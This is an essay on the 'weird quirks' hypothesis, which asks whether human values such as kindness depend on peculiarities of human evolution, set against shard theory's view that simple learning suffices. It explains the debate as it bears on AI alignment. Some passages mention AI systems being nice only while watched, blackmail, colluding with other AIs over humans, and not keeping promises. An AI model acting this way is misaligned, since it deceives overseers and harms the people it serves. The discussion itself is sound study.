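# Do human values depend on quirks of human evolution?

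## What the hypothesis claims and how it could be tested

The informally named "weird quirks" hypothesis is that people develop human values because of peculiar features that natural selection left in the human mind, so a mind without those features would not develop them. If the hypothesis is right, a mind that had never felt pain or needed an ally would probably not come to care when somebody else got hurt, even if it were highly intelligent and knew a great deal about people. In people, that concern would have grown out of pain and a long dependence on other members of the group, and knowledge alone would not replace either. Opponents think that a fairly simple learning process with fairly simple rewards produces such concern without special tuning.

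Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, developed much of the hypothesis's present form in essays from 2007 to 2009, now collected on the website Read the Sequences. *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) traces the variety of human desires to the many different things that once helped people's ancestors reproduce. *Value is Fragile* (January 2009) warns against losing any of these desires and claims that a future without "detailed reliable inheritance" from human morals would contain almost nothing of worth. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an essay on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restate the position and describe friendship as "a distant echo of our need for allies in a tribal setting".

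In 2022 Quintin Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, complained that people who think about AI safety commonly assume human value formation occupies some "weird parochial corner" of the possible processes. He thought the assumption was mistaken. *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022) proposes instead that values are context-dependent influences on decisions, built up by reinforcement during a person's life. Both camps came to the question through AI. If human values depend on human quirks, an engineer who wants a machine to share those values has to supply the quirks or find a substitute, but if they don't, ordinary training may achieve much of this.

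### What goes into a value

A value is a lasting influence on what someone chooses and endorses, which sets it apart from a belief or a skill. Pope illustrated this with an imaginary pill on AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research. Someone who writes better Python than JavaScript would not object to a pill that improved their JavaScript until it was better than their Python. But the same person wants to remain a good person, and would mind if that changed. Pope added that endorsement is partly social, since people give each other feedback about which preferences they would like each other to have.

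Natural selection makes heritable traits more common when their bearers leave more descendants. It shaped the human genome mostly while people lived in foraging groups, and the conditions of that life are called the ancestral environment. Yudkowsky uses the sense of taste as an example in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce and critical foods, and a liking for them led people to calories. Our taste buds are the same today, but calories are no longer scarce in rich countries. A scoop of ice cream combines more sugar, fat and salt than foragers ever found in one food.

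A taste bud, however, is only a sensor connected to the circuits that reinforce behaviour, so eating something sweet makes a person want more things like it, but the person has to learn how to get them. In *Willpower, Human and Machine* on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of his own hunger, which came from evolution, while he worked out for himself how to satisfy it with a slice of Swiss cheese from the fridge.

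Value formation, the process by which an individual comes to have values during life, therefore draws on a learning algorithm, an inborn reward system and the individual's surroundings. The learning algorithm is the rule by which a brain or an AI system changes with experience. The inborn reward system is the set of brain circuits that the genes specify and that mark some states and events as good or bad. The surroundings include other people and their culture. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, gives an example that involves all three. Someone tells a joke, and a friend, who is part of that person's surroundings, smiles. The reward system responds to the smile, and the learning algorithm then strengthens and generalises the thoughts that led up to it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend. After enough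 such episodes, the person has a standing inclination towards friendship that the genes did not specify.

People disagree about how much the genome specifies. Pope said on AXRP that it sets the starting state of the cortex, but that this specification carries rather little information about behaviour, with some exceptions in circuits that the genome wires directly. Someone who thinks the genome specifies much more will expect more quirks.

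### Why people use contraception

Selection favoured genes according to their inclusive genetic fitness, which is the number of copies that ended up in later generations, in relatives as well as descendants. Yet people who understand this use contraception and feel no conflict. This is the standard example of inner misalignment, in which a learned or evolved system pursues something other than the criterion it was trained or selected on.

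Yudkowsky argues in *Thou Art Godshatter* that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, and that the brains of earlier animals could not have represented one. Nor could those brains foresee that a child who eats fatty food now will survive the winter. In his account, selection could instead build rewards for immediate events, such as eating fatty food or having sex, that had tended to precede reproduction over many generations. When brains that could plan evolved, they planned how to get these existing rewards, which was a much smaller change than rebuilding the whole system around fitness. Sexual pleasure doesn't depend on whether conception is possible, so once contraceptives existed, people could have the pleasure without reproducing.

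People who write about AI conclude from this that a system may well not want what its training selected for, but not everyone agrees. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that fitness was never the thing selected for, only a measure of how strongly selection acts on a trait. What was selected was traits such as an interest in sex, which people still have. On that reading, the analogy suggests that AI systems will mostly do what their training selected for. The two sides disagree mainly about what to count as the target, rather than about what happened to human beings.

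The example shows that human values differ from the criterion that selection applied, but this does not establish the weird quirks hypothesis, because the values people got instead may not be unusual. Any species that learned from short-term rewards and then became clever enough to invent contraceptives might end up in the same position, and some of these species might be kind. The values a person develops during life also differ from the reward system that shaped them. A person may refuse heroin solely because it would strongly activate their reward circuits, which is hard to explain if people simply value whatever those circuits respond to most.

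### Where, how sensitive, how rare

It helps to take the hypothesis apart, because evidence on one part of it often passes for evidence on the whole.

Human values could depend on the brain's learning algorithm, on inborn rewards, or on upbringing and culture. If they depend on the learning algorithm, an AI system that learns by a different rule may not acquire them, whatever its designers reward. If they depend on inborn rewards, designers could in principle copy those rewards, provided neuroscientists could find them. If they depend mostly on upbringing and culture, the accidents that shaped them were more historical than evolutionary. These factors can also combine. *Human Values Are Contingent*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that culture's effects depended on the brains it acted on, so another species would have reacted differently to the same events, and its history would have diverged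 more and more from human history.

Sensitivity is how much the resulting values change when the process that forms them changes a little. The size of the change to the process matters, because values might survive if the pleasure that children take in a smile were weakened, but not if it were removed. It also matters which changes in the resulting values count. Somebody who loves beetles and dislikes dogs has unusual values, but not dangerous ones. Yudkowsky has more serious changes in mind. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he says that losing any one of the human qualities of sympathy, boredom and consciousness would destroy most of the value he expects from the future.

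The remaining question is rarity. A feature is idiosyncratic if it is unlikely to arise again in another evolving species or another training process, and the answer can be very different for the two. Something that evolves in every social animal may never appear in a machine that has no body and no offspring. Yudkowsky and Soares make this distinction themselves. They would not be shocked if only 1 per cent of alien species cared about outsiders like us, but they think such care is much more likely to exist in an alien society than to appear spontaneously in an AI.

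A little probability shows how the last two questions fit together. Let F stand for a mind's having the suspected features, and V for its coming to hold broadly human values. Then

P(V) = P(F) × P(V | F) + P(not F) × P(V | not F).

The hypothesis is that P(V) is low for minds with some other origin. For P(V) to be low, the features must be rare, or the first term could be large, and minds without them must seldom reach human values, or the second term will be large. Suppose, for illustration, that only one mind in a hundred has the features but half of the minds without them reach human values anyway. P(V) is then about a half, and the rarity of the features hardly matters. P(V) is also a half if no mind can reach human values without the features, but half of all minds have them and every mind that has them reaches human values.

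Human values could be unlikely to evolve even if each feature they require is likely. If they required ten separate features, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of arising, all ten would arise together only about 11 per cent of the time. Much of the intuition that human values are fragile seems to rest on this kind of calculation, which depends on the chances being independent. If the features tend to arise together, for example because group life produces most of them, the figure could be close to 80 per cent.

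### Specialised does not mean idiosyncratic

Nettle and Heintz describe evolutionary psychology as an account of the mind as a small set of mechanisms that all humans share, that have a clear functional organisation, and that selection shaped in an ancestral population. These mechanisms are specialised, meaning that selection shaped each one to solve a particular ancestral problem. This doesn't settle whether other species would evolve the same solution. Other traits are by-products, which selection did not favour for themselves but which came along with a trait it did favour. By-products too may be common or rare.

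| | Likely to arise again | Unlikely to arise again (idiosyncratic) |
|---|---|---|
| **Specialised** | Eyes, which evolved many times in separate lineages | The ring of 22 fleshy feelers round the snout of the star-nosed mole, with which it finds prey by touch |
| **By-product** | The sound of a heartbeat, which comes with almost any heart that has valves | The blind spot in the vertebrate eye, which octopuses, with separately evolved eyes, do not have |

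The blind spot and the eye itself sit in opposite corners of the table. Seeing was useful to both vertebrates and octopuses, and both evolved an eye with a lens and a retina. In vertebrates, the nerve fibres happen to run in front of the light-sensitive cells and have to leave through a hole in the retina, which causes the blind spot. In octopuses, the fibres run behind those cells, so there is no blind spot. The same organ can therefore have a purpose shared by many kinds of animal and a flaw found in only one way of building it.

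Values could fall anywhere in this table. A taste for sugar is specialised, but natural selection would favour it in any animal that lives partly on ripe fruit. People's wince when a stranger drops a rock on their foot is harder to place. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that it is a lucky by-product of ancestors using their own brains to predict other people's. If it is instead part of caring for helpless young, which many lineages evolved to do, it moves to the left-hand column.

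If psychologists proved that people have a mechanism for detecting cheats, and that selection shaped it for exchange among foragers, the mechanism would go in the top row, but they still wouldn't know which column. Exchange between individuals who meet repeatedly may pose much the same problem wherever it occurs. Evidence that a feature is specialised therefore cannot establish the hypothesis without further evidence that the feature is rare and that values depend on it. The hypothesis could still be true if the mechanism didn't exist, because values could depend on an idiosyncratic by-product instead.

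### Versions of the claim and what they predict

People who argue about the hypothesis are often defending or attacking claims of quite different strength.

In the strong version of the hypothesis, most human values depend on many peculiar features at once, in both the learning algorithm and the rewards, and losing almost any of them ruins the outcome. *Value is Fragile* comes close to this version. Yudkowsky takes a weaker position in *In Praise of Boredom*, where he allows that "we might even want to be friends" with an alien species that independently evolved just his short list of qualities.

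The moderate version claims that a few central values, above all concern for others, depend on a small number of inborn rewards, such as pleasure in company or distress at another's distress. On this view, a mind that lacks these rewards would not acquire the values through intelligence alone. But the exact strength of the rewards is not critical, and other social species could evolve them too.

On the minimal version of the hypothesis, selection shaped the details of human values, such as which foods people like or how much they mind losing status, so a mind with another history would differ in these details. Hardly anyone denies this, and Pope does not. Evidence for the minimal version does not support the other versions.

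| Kind of evidence | Strong version | Moderate version | Minimal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Little resembling human concern for others outside close relatives | Concern for others in several social lineages, which fades when researchers block the relevant reward | Different tastes in different species |
| People with unusual senses, genes, brains or upbringings | One missing feature, such as pain, distorts values widely | Most missing features do little; a missing social reward damages concern for others | Differences of taste and emphasis |
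| Psychological tests | Many narrow mechanisms that fit ancestral life, or odd by-products of them | A few such mechanisms, mainly social | Compatible with any result |
| AI systems | Systems can describe human values but abandon them in unfamiliar situations | Systems acquire them only with suitable rewards or with a substitute that people supply | Ordinary training can produce the central values, with some odd details |

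All of these tests are confounded. A person born without the sense of pain still has the rest of a human genome and was usually raised by parents. If such a person turns out kind, pain is not necessary for kindness in someone who has everything else that people have. That counts heavily against the strong version, but it is little evidence about a mind that differs from ours in many ways at once. Animals differ from us in more ways, but they share a long ancestry with us, so a reward system common to rats and humans may have been inherited from one ancestor and count as a single origin.

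AI systems pose a different difficulty because language models learn from text written by people, who had whatever quirks the hypothesis requires. A model that behaves kindly may therefore have learned from people something it would never have developed on its own. This would still be very good news for an engineer, but it wouldn't change how rare the underlying features are. A model may also have learned to talk like a kind person without acquiring any lasting preference for kindness. Researchers can tell the difference only by observing its choices in situations unlike its training.

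There is very little direct evidence about rarity. We know of no other species that builds civilisations, and we can't rerun human evolution, so for now much of the case has to rest on arguments about how humans came to be as they are.

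## The case from evolutionary history that human values are an accident

Yudkowsky and Soares make roughly the following argument across several essays. Natural selection favored only reproduction, but it left people with many separate desires, and losing just one of the more important ones could ruin the future. Concern for others came from a shortcut that happened to be easy in primate brains. Good parents and a good culture can bring it out only in a brain that already has the right machinery. A mind with a different origin is therefore very unlikely to acquire human values. Much of this is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much follows from each step.

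### One criterion and many desires

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky allows that an animal could in principle want only to leave copies of its genes. It would eat because it knew it would otherwise starve and explore because it knew exploring tends to be useful, but it would have no use for sweets or contraceptives. He says natural selection instead produced separate rewards for food, sex, building nests, scaring off competitors, helping siblings, forming alliances and winning arguments. He calls the result "godshatter", a single aim broken into "a thousand shards of desire".

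Human values are partly an accident of timing. Yudkowsky mentions the novel *The Mote in God's Eye*, in which intelligent aliens kept evolving for so long that they gradually became true maximisers of reproduction. Humans became intelligent and learned about evolution before anything similar had happened to them.

This seems right as a description of people, but little on the list would be useful only to a primate. Helping siblings and forming alliances benefit many animals, so the desires of another lineage might overlap heavily with ours. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares hopes nobody disputes that people regularly trade reproduction off against other things. The hypothesis needs what he treats as a further claim, that niceness is "not particularly canonical", by which he seems to mean that other processes would not tend to arrive at it.

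### What the loss of one value would do

*Value is Fragile*, also on Read the Sequences, describes minds that lack just one human value. A mind without boredom finds the best experience it can and replays it forever. A mind that wants to feel it has made a discovery or helped a friend, but doesn't care whether it really has, gives itself the feeling. A mind that places no value on experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure this is possible. He thinks there is more than one value whose loss would be this bad, but not that this is true of every value.

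Boredom is useful because it pushes people to try new things, and every mind has to divide its time between doing that and repeating the best it has found. Computer scientists call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Yudkowsky argues that most minds that handled this trade-off well would explore only while exploring was likely to be worthwhile, then keep repeating their best option. Humans, however, want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake. His argument is weaker in a changing world, where exploring stays useful, but it still shows that a mind can need something like boredom without having the human kind.

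Something can be complex without being fragile, though people often confuse the two properties. A long novel is still readable with a misprint almost anywhere, whereas a short password fails if one character is wrong. Yudkowsky defines the complexity of value in *Complexity of value*, last edited in 2016, as the claim that an AI would need a large amount of data in its goals to act well without learning anything more from humans.

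The LessWrong essay *On the fragility of values* argues that values are fragile when people try to define them, but fairly robust once they are completely defined. Let U measure everything people value, correctly and in full, and let W be an irrelevant goal scored between 0 and 1. An AI that maximises U + W ends up at most one unit of U below an AI that maximises U alone, because W can never make up for a larger loss. If one unit is small on the scale of U, the world still turns out well. On this view, adding an irrelevant goal may do little harm, although leaving out something people value could still be a disaster.

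These arguments don't address where values come from. *Value is Fragile* concerns how a small change in a powerful mind's values would affect the future, not how sensitive those values are to the process that formed them. Boredom, for example, could be indispensable to a good future and still arise in nearly every evolved mind. A commenter on Soares's essay *Niceness is unnatural* asked for a direct argument that values are highly sensitive to that process, because whether its details matter depends on this.

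### Why people wince

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer a history of concern for others, in the online supplement to their book. Our hominid ancestors competed with one another and took part in tribal politics, so they benefited from knowing who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Brains are complicated and hard to predict, but hominids had similar brains, so one could predict another by pretending to have the other's wishes and knowledge and seeing what thoughts came up.

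This pretence affected the pretender's own feelings. Someone who sees a man drop a rock on his toe automatically imagines what is going on in his head. Some of the imagined pain turns into real discomfort, and the observer winces. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that people later came to use the same machinery to model themselves. They add that in humans, friendship, romantic love and love of family blurred together into a general goodwill.

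Soares makes a similar argument in *Niceness is unnatural*. If people model themselves and others with the same architecture, the two kinds of model have compatible formats, so imagining someone else's pain easily leads to feeling it. An AI might have nothing that corresponds exactly to an emotion, and many separate parts of it might play the role that pain plays in us. It would then have no single part that imagining someone else's pain could trigger.

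The story depends on several conditions. The predictor's brain had to resemble the brains around it, or using it as a model would have given wrong predictions. Allies had to shift often enough to make prediction useful. Our ancestors must also have been too poor at explicit reasoning to predict other people that way, or they could have done so without imagining themselves in other people's place. An AI doesn't meet the first condition. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it has no toes and no nervous system that signals pain, so it cannot discover that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining stubbing its own, and it has to learn from scratch what people are like.

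Wincing at another person's pain is not enough to make someone kind. A person can relieve the discomfort by looking away, and a torturer also needs a good idea of what hurts. Something else has to turn the discomfort into a wish for the other person to be well, and the account explains little about how this happens. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that people sometimes switch this response off. If people do this mainly towards enemies, selection has probably adjusted the response to suit alliances, and it would be better to call it a specialised trait than an accident.

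### A guess about the past

Yudkowsky and Soares present the story as a guess and concede that it is oversimplified and that its roots may "stretch back far before primates". This concession matters more than they suggest, because if the roots are that old, hominid politics did not produce the wince, and many other animals should have something like it. The wince would then be much less idiosyncratic than the story implies. Experiments on helping in other species can check whether other animals have a similar response.

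Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book argues through parables and analogies and has no theory that data could refute. That seems too harsh for the empathy story, which researchers can test. If people feel for others by running their own pain system, people born unable to feel pain should find empathy difficult. Until there are results from such tests, though, the story is only a plausible reconstruction of how concern for others could have come about by luck, and is not evidence that it did.

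In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares calls the story that empathy comes from shared models one example of a more general fact, that minds with different architectures are liable to respond differently to the same training. His case therefore doesn't depend on the story being true. If empathy comes from some other specific mechanism, an AI may lack that one too.

But nobody knows how many evolutionary routes lead to concern for others, and there could be many even if the human one depended on luck. Suppose the human route had one chance in a thousand of occurring. If there were 500 such routes, each equally unlikely and all independent, a lineage would have about a 39 per cent chance of taking at least one.

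Soares's best answer is that minds that develop differently may end up with different values. Even minds that adopt some of their partners' aims can differ in how many they adopt and how strongly, how patient they are, which kinds of cheating they notice, and where they draw the line between tolerance and friendship. Power corrupts people, and a slightly different sort of power might corrupt another mind in a way that nobody had thought to guard against. This is a real difficulty, but people also differ a great deal on all of these points, and most are still recognisably kind. So the answer again depends on how much minds can vary in these ways and still be kind.

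Another reader of *Niceness is unnatural*, who had reviewed most of the posts on shard theory, accepted that the ancestral environment gave human niceness its particular form. But the reader argued that once you know the design of the human mind, you learn nothing more from this history about which values the mind will form. Another commenter proposed "Niceness is contingent" as a better title, arguing that niceness occurs often and reliably in nature.

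### Aliens, insects and robot arms

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who became good at mathematics before they began to live in larger groups, to show that other evolutionary routes need not lead to kindness. These aliens might have an exact instinct for kinship, and sense that one individual shares 50 per cent of their "provenance" and another only 12.5 per cent, the figures for a human's full sibling and first cousin. Under the standard rule in biology, worked out by W. D. Hamilton in the 1960s, selection favours helping a relative when the relative's gain, multiplied by the relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss. A first cousin would have to gain more than eight times what the helper lost. An alien that followed this rule exactly would do nothing for a stranger out of fellow feeling, and its alliances with strangers would rest on explicit agreement.

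We can easily imagine such aliens, but that doesn't tell us how common they are. In humans, the only case we know, explicit arithmetic came long after group life. The supplement's other example is closer to a real case, since ants live in huge colonies of close relatives. An intelligent species with the same pattern of relatedness might never need the general sense of alliance that helped our ancestors. Ants show that large-scale cooperation can exist without general goodwill, but we don't know whether a species like that could also become intelligent enough to build a civilisation.

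Yudkowsky and Soares use a robot arm as an analogy for AI. A robot arm runs on electricity and works well without blood, though someone who had studied only biological arms might expect it to need soft skin and vessels that carry an oxygen-rich fluid. They conclude that an AI can likewise do what human minds do without the parts that were easy for evolution to build.

The analogy is convincing against anyone who thinks intelligence requires kindness. But robot arms have joints too, because an arm that can't bend can't reach much. We can't tell from the analogy whether kindness is more like blood or more like a joint. To find out, we would have to know which problems a mind has to solve and whether caring about others is a common way to solve them.

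### Cooperation without caring

One such problem is how to get along with others who have aims of their own. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares sets out the case against his own view. Sociopathy has not spread to the whole human population, as it might have if indifference to others were the most successful strategy. People can detect cheats and can often tell when someone who wants a deal doesn't care about them, so people benefit from caring about others in a way that others can check.

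Game theory makes the objection more general. Suppose two players meet repeatedly. In each round, both get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. One player uses Tit for Tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move. After each round, there is a chance w of another. Against this player, constant cooperation earns 3/(1 − w) points on average, and constant cheating earns 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperation does better whenever w is above one half, whether or not the players are primates.

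One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *The curious case of pretty good human inner outer alignment* draws on Skyrms's books on the evolution of the social contract and the stag hunt to explain human niceness. Genes spread geographically, so an animal's neighbours tend to follow the same strategy as it does, and cooperators mostly meet other cooperators. Many animals are friendly to each other for such reasons, though they do plenty of unfriendly things too. The participant doubts that this would help with a powerful AI, which would not have evolved alongside us and would have very little reason to treat its choices as linked to ours.

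Soares replies that a mind can cooperate without caring, for example by building up a record of honesty, making its thoughts easy for others to read, or merging completely with its allies. A mind that cooperates only for the benefits can also stop when its partner has nothing left to offer. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, extends the point to an AI that did value something like keeping promises. It argues that the AI's version of this value would differ from ours in the specifics, and that the best way to satisfy it would almost certainly not involve happy, free people. Cooperation can also leave outsiders worse off. *The AI Safety Book*, a textbook, warns that competition between groups could lead AI systems to favour one another over humans.

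This reply is stronger for machines than for animals. An animal can't let its rivals inspect its mind or merge with them, so real concern that shows in its face and conduct may be one of the easier ways for it to win trust. An AI might have other ways to win trust, because engineers might be able to inspect or copy it. The reciprocity objection therefore suggests that kindness is less rare among evolved species, but it gives much less reason to expect kindness in an AI.

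Soares adds that a mind might discard kindness later. He imagines an AI that is nice only when there is a smiling human in front of its camera. When it notices the inconsistency, it could extend its niceness to people it can't see, or it could drop it altogether in favor of other tools, on game-theoretic grounds. The reader who had reviewed the shard theory posts replied, under *Niceness is unnatural*, that an agent that already values altruism and endorses valuing it would try to avoid changes it could foresee removing that value. Both may be right, since Soares's worry applies best before the value has taken hold. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly* nice, a LessWrong question, reports Paul Christiano's view that AI will quite plausibly be at least somewhat nice, much as humans are somewhat nice to animals, and describes the dispute as unresolved.

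### Parents and levers

If kindness doesn't come from intelligence or from the pressure to cooperate, perhaps people could raise an AI to be kind. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has proposed that researchers ask parents, grandparents and preschool teachers for help giving AI human goals. *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations* reviews De Kai's book *Raising AI*, which treats AI systems as children to bring up.

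Yudkowsky had argued against this idea years earlier, in Read the Sequences' *Detached Lever Fallacy*. The title comes from a television plot he had heard about, in which the heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through solid objects. Their captain pries a control lever off its bridge and takes it home, and his own ship can then pass through solid objects too. A real lever would do nothing without the machinery it controls. Yudkowsky thinks people make the captain's mistake about children because they can see the upbringing, which varies between families, but not the brain machinery that nearly every child has.

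An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always has a thick coat, because it must also sense the cold and grow fur in response. An onlooker may still attribute the coat entirely to the cold. Likewise, a child who returns kindness for kindness is responding in a way that evolved through selection. Yudkowsky notes that a lizard could not learn what humans learn at college. Children who grow up hearing a mixture of languages without a full grammar turn it into a fully grammatical creole, so they must contribute something themselves.

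The argument shows that loving treatment can't be expected to work on every mind, but it doesn't settle how elaborate or specific the machinery for responding to it has to be. Children learn to read, although writing is too recent for selection to have built a mechanism for it, so some conditional responses must come from more general abilities. If kindness is like reading, the machinery it needs may be fairly simple. Yudkowsky also assumed that programmers would have to write a response such as resentment into an AI line by line. Barnett and colleagues observe that the bad behaviour he and Soares now cite in AI systems, such as blackmail and antisemitism, is distinctly human, although no programmer wrote it in line by line.

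### Christianity and the end of slavery

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that culture adds further accidents. People's values depend on the arguments they hear, which depend partly on which ideas spread well. The supplement's example is the belief that all human beings have equal standing in heaven because God made them. This belief played a part in ending most slavery. It may also have helped Christianity survive, because Christians who cared about distant souls sent missionaries to convert them. Yudkowsky and Soares would like to think that humanity would have come to oppose slavery without such a religion, but they say history did not go that way. They add that nobody has really tested whether a society can remain universalist for a century or two after people stop believing in a universalist religion.

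Like the empathy story, this example is a single history, so it can't show what would have happened otherwise. Christians owned slaves for many centuries, and plenty of them defended slavery from the Bible, so the belief was clearly not enough to end slavery. Christianity also wasn't the only source of universalism. In China, Mozi taught impartial concern for everyone about four centuries before Christ, although his followers did not abolish slavery. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that there is surely more than one way to arrive at concern for every sentient being.

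If they are right about slavery, the accident happened in history, to people whose brains were already much like ours. In that case, human quirks were not enough to produce universal concern, and anyone who wants a machine to have it would need to supply more than those quirks. But the slavery example also suggests that what people learn during their lives can greatly change whom they care about. Barnett and colleagues emphasize that such learning is predictable. Someone who grows up where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably agree. Yudkowsky's *Detached Lever Fallacy*, on Read the Sequences, gives an opposing example, the Soviet Union's failure to raise selfless workers through posters and childhood indoctrination. Upbringing evidently affects some values strongly and others much less, and neither example explains why.

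## The case that a simple learning process is enough

Shard theory tries to explain how upbringing shapes a person's values. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner assume that most of the cortex starts out with more or less random wiring. It learns a model of the world by predicting sensory input, while inborn circuits elsewhere in the brain reward certain events. They think these processes are almost enough to produce human values. Evolution also added some biases, for example towards food and company, but in their view these are simple, and humans share most of them with other mammals or at least with other social primates. David Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* extends the theory to AI models trained by reinforcement.

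### How a friendship grows

Suppose Anna tells Ben a joke and he smiles, as in CHAI's example. Just before the smile, Anna had decided to sit next to Ben, remembered what he finds funny, and wondered about lunch. The smile sets off her inborn reward, which strengthens all three thoughts a little, so each is more likely to come up in a similar situation. But Anna thinks about lunch just as often when nobody smiles, so that thought gains nothing over many days. The decision to sit next to Ben keeps getting stronger because it regularly comes before smiles.

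In the 1950s, the psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller proposed a learning rule that illustrates how quickly rewards could build a tendency. Let p be the probability that Anna sits next to Ben when she can. Each time she does and is rewarded with a smile, p rises to p + a(1 − p), where a is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If p starts at 0.1 and a is 0.2, one smile raises p to 0.28, five raise it to about 0.71 and ten to about 0.90. Shard theory isn't committed to this rule, but it does require that small, repeated rewards produce a strong tendency.

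So far Anna has only a habit, which becomes more like a value once it draws on her knowledge of the world. Pope and colleagues describe this change in a baby who likes juice. The baby learns to grab the pouch, then to move around looking for it, and then to keep track of where it might be. Anna likewise learns where Ben lives, what upsets him, and that he smiles more when his life is going well. Many of his smiles then come after she has asked herself what would make him happy, so the reward strengthens the asking too. Eventually she may help him even when he will never find out.

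This last step is the weakest. Flattery gets smiles too, and the story doesn't explain why Anna's concern for Ben should grow faster than her skill at charming him. Perhaps people are bad enough at deceiving each other that concern works better than charm. Or perhaps some inborn reward responds to more than smiles, in which case human values would depend on quirks of human evolution after all.

Pope and Turner expect values formed this way to depend on the situation. Turner finds that he makes plans with friends more readily when he is already with them. Similarly, the two argue that people care more about a child drowning in front of them than about distant strangers because most of their past rewards for helping children came face to face. These tendencies were shaped by past reward but are not aimed at getting more of it, which is why someone may refuse heroin.

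In shard theory, conflicting values compete in a kind of bidding. Stephan Guyenet's book *The Hungry Brain* describes something similar in the lamprey, a jawless fish. One region of its brain handles fleeing and another handles tracking prey. Each sends a signal to a structure called the striatum, which lets only the strongest signal control the muscles. This example makes the bidding more believable, but the lamprey's brain regions seem to have their jobs from the start, whereas shard theory requires that people learn most of their values.

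*Shard Theory – Is It True for Humans?* (2024) compares the theory with psychology and neuroscience. It finds that the theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, but that it leaves out top-down influences on what people value. Someone who reads a book about factory farming, for instance, may at once stop wanting meat at home, at work and in restaurants, without a separate reward in each place. The theory is also hard to refute directly, because the right history of rewards could produce nearly any value. Its defenders suggest attacking its assumptions instead, for example by showing that the brain doesn't learn by reinforcement. They also admit that new mothers' immediate care for their babies and salt-deprived rats' appetite for salt fit inborn machinery better than they fit the simplest version of the theory.

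### What evolution adds once the brain is known

Pope's main argument is that evolution never acted on anyone's values directly. It shaped the learning algorithm and the inborn rewards, and these produced the person's values in whatever surroundings the person had. Let L be the learning algorithm, R the rewards, S the surroundings and E the whole evolutionary history. Pope's claim is then that

P(values | L, R, S, E) = P(values | L, R, S).

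In statistical terms, L, R and S screen off E. If you know exactly what went into a cake and how the cook baked it, you learn nothing more about its taste by finding out who wrote the recipe.

Pope used this to weigh evidence about how training will shape an AI's goals. He gave about 66 per cent of the weight to human learning, 4 per cent to human evolution, and the remaining 30 per cent to everything else, including game theory, economics, microbial ecology and machine learning experiments. He had not thought very hard about the figures. One of his reasons for giving human learning more weight than evolution is that training an AI resembles a person's learning much more than it resembles natural selection. Another is that billions of people have learned values, with slightly different brains and upbringings, while the human species evolved only once.

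People who use contraception as a warning about AI often describe modern humans as a system that evolution trained on the savannah and then released into cities. Pope objects that each person learns their values afresh. Someone who grew up with contraceptives and ice cream did not first learn their values in a world without them, so foragers and city dwellers are two separate training runs of similar brains. This seems right, and it makes contraception a poor model of an AI that behaves well in training and badly afterwards. But people do sometimes move between environments during their lives. One critic of Pope mentions a person who grows up among trustworthy people and is then easily exploited somewhere less friendly.

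Pope looks at individual lives and finds a fairly simple relation between what people have found rewarding and what they come to want. A person who grew up fond of dogs probably doesn't want a future without dogs, or one in which dogs suffer. Pope thinks this would still be true if the person became enormously powerful.

But the rewards themselves may be the evolutionary quirk that human values depend on. Another critic pointed out that reward circuits hardly differ between people, and argued that the dog lover turns out well only because those circuits already support compassion. If so, the billions of human cases are much less informative than they look. We couldn't learn what gravity does to bones by comparing people who all grew up on Earth, no matter how many we studied. Similarly, we can't learn what a mind that didn't find smiles rewarding would value by studying a billion people who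 do. Pope concedes that people sample only a small part of the range of possible learning processes, and adds that evolution samples an even smaller part. That is a good reason to prefer human learning as evidence, though its sample is still narrow.

The equation holds even if the weird quirks hypothesis is true, because it applies to a person whose R is already known. For an alien or an AI whose R is unknown, its history is informative, since a history of living in groups makes social rewards more likely.

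Pope replies that if someone's reward for playing with dogs were slightly stronger, they would like dogs a bit more, but would not want to cover the universe with microscopic dog faces. He also cites people blind from birth, who acquire human values without any visual rewards. Finally, he argues that engineers don't need to copy the brain's rewards, since they can train an AI on human judgements instead.

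Pope's most interesting reply is about compassion. An inborn circuit can't recognise compassion, so the most it can do is reward actions that compassion probably caused. He calls this a very dumb approach that still works, and infers that the problem can't be very hard. This is evidence against the idea that human kindness needed a precisely tuned reward. The strength of that evidence depends on how many other crude rewards would also have worked, and we have seen only one set of them in our own species. Some people with the usual upbringing become sociopaths, which suggests that not every set would work.

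### A coincidence of one in a thousand

Pope also thinks his opponents' view makes human values too much of a coincidence. If the human way of forming values is one odd case among a great many, it was very unlikely in advance. He thinks values like ours are the default result of applying a simple learning process to a somewhat complex set of rewards. By his account, this view is therefore much better at retrodiction, meaning that what has already happened is more probable under it.

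To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that on the weird quirks view there are 1,000 equally likely ways of forming values, including ours, while on Pope's view ours has a probability of 1 in 2. Our way of forming values is then 500 times as likely on Pope's view. By Bayes' rule, someone who first thought the weird quirks view ten times as likely as Pope's should now think Pope's view 50 times as likely as the weird quirks view.

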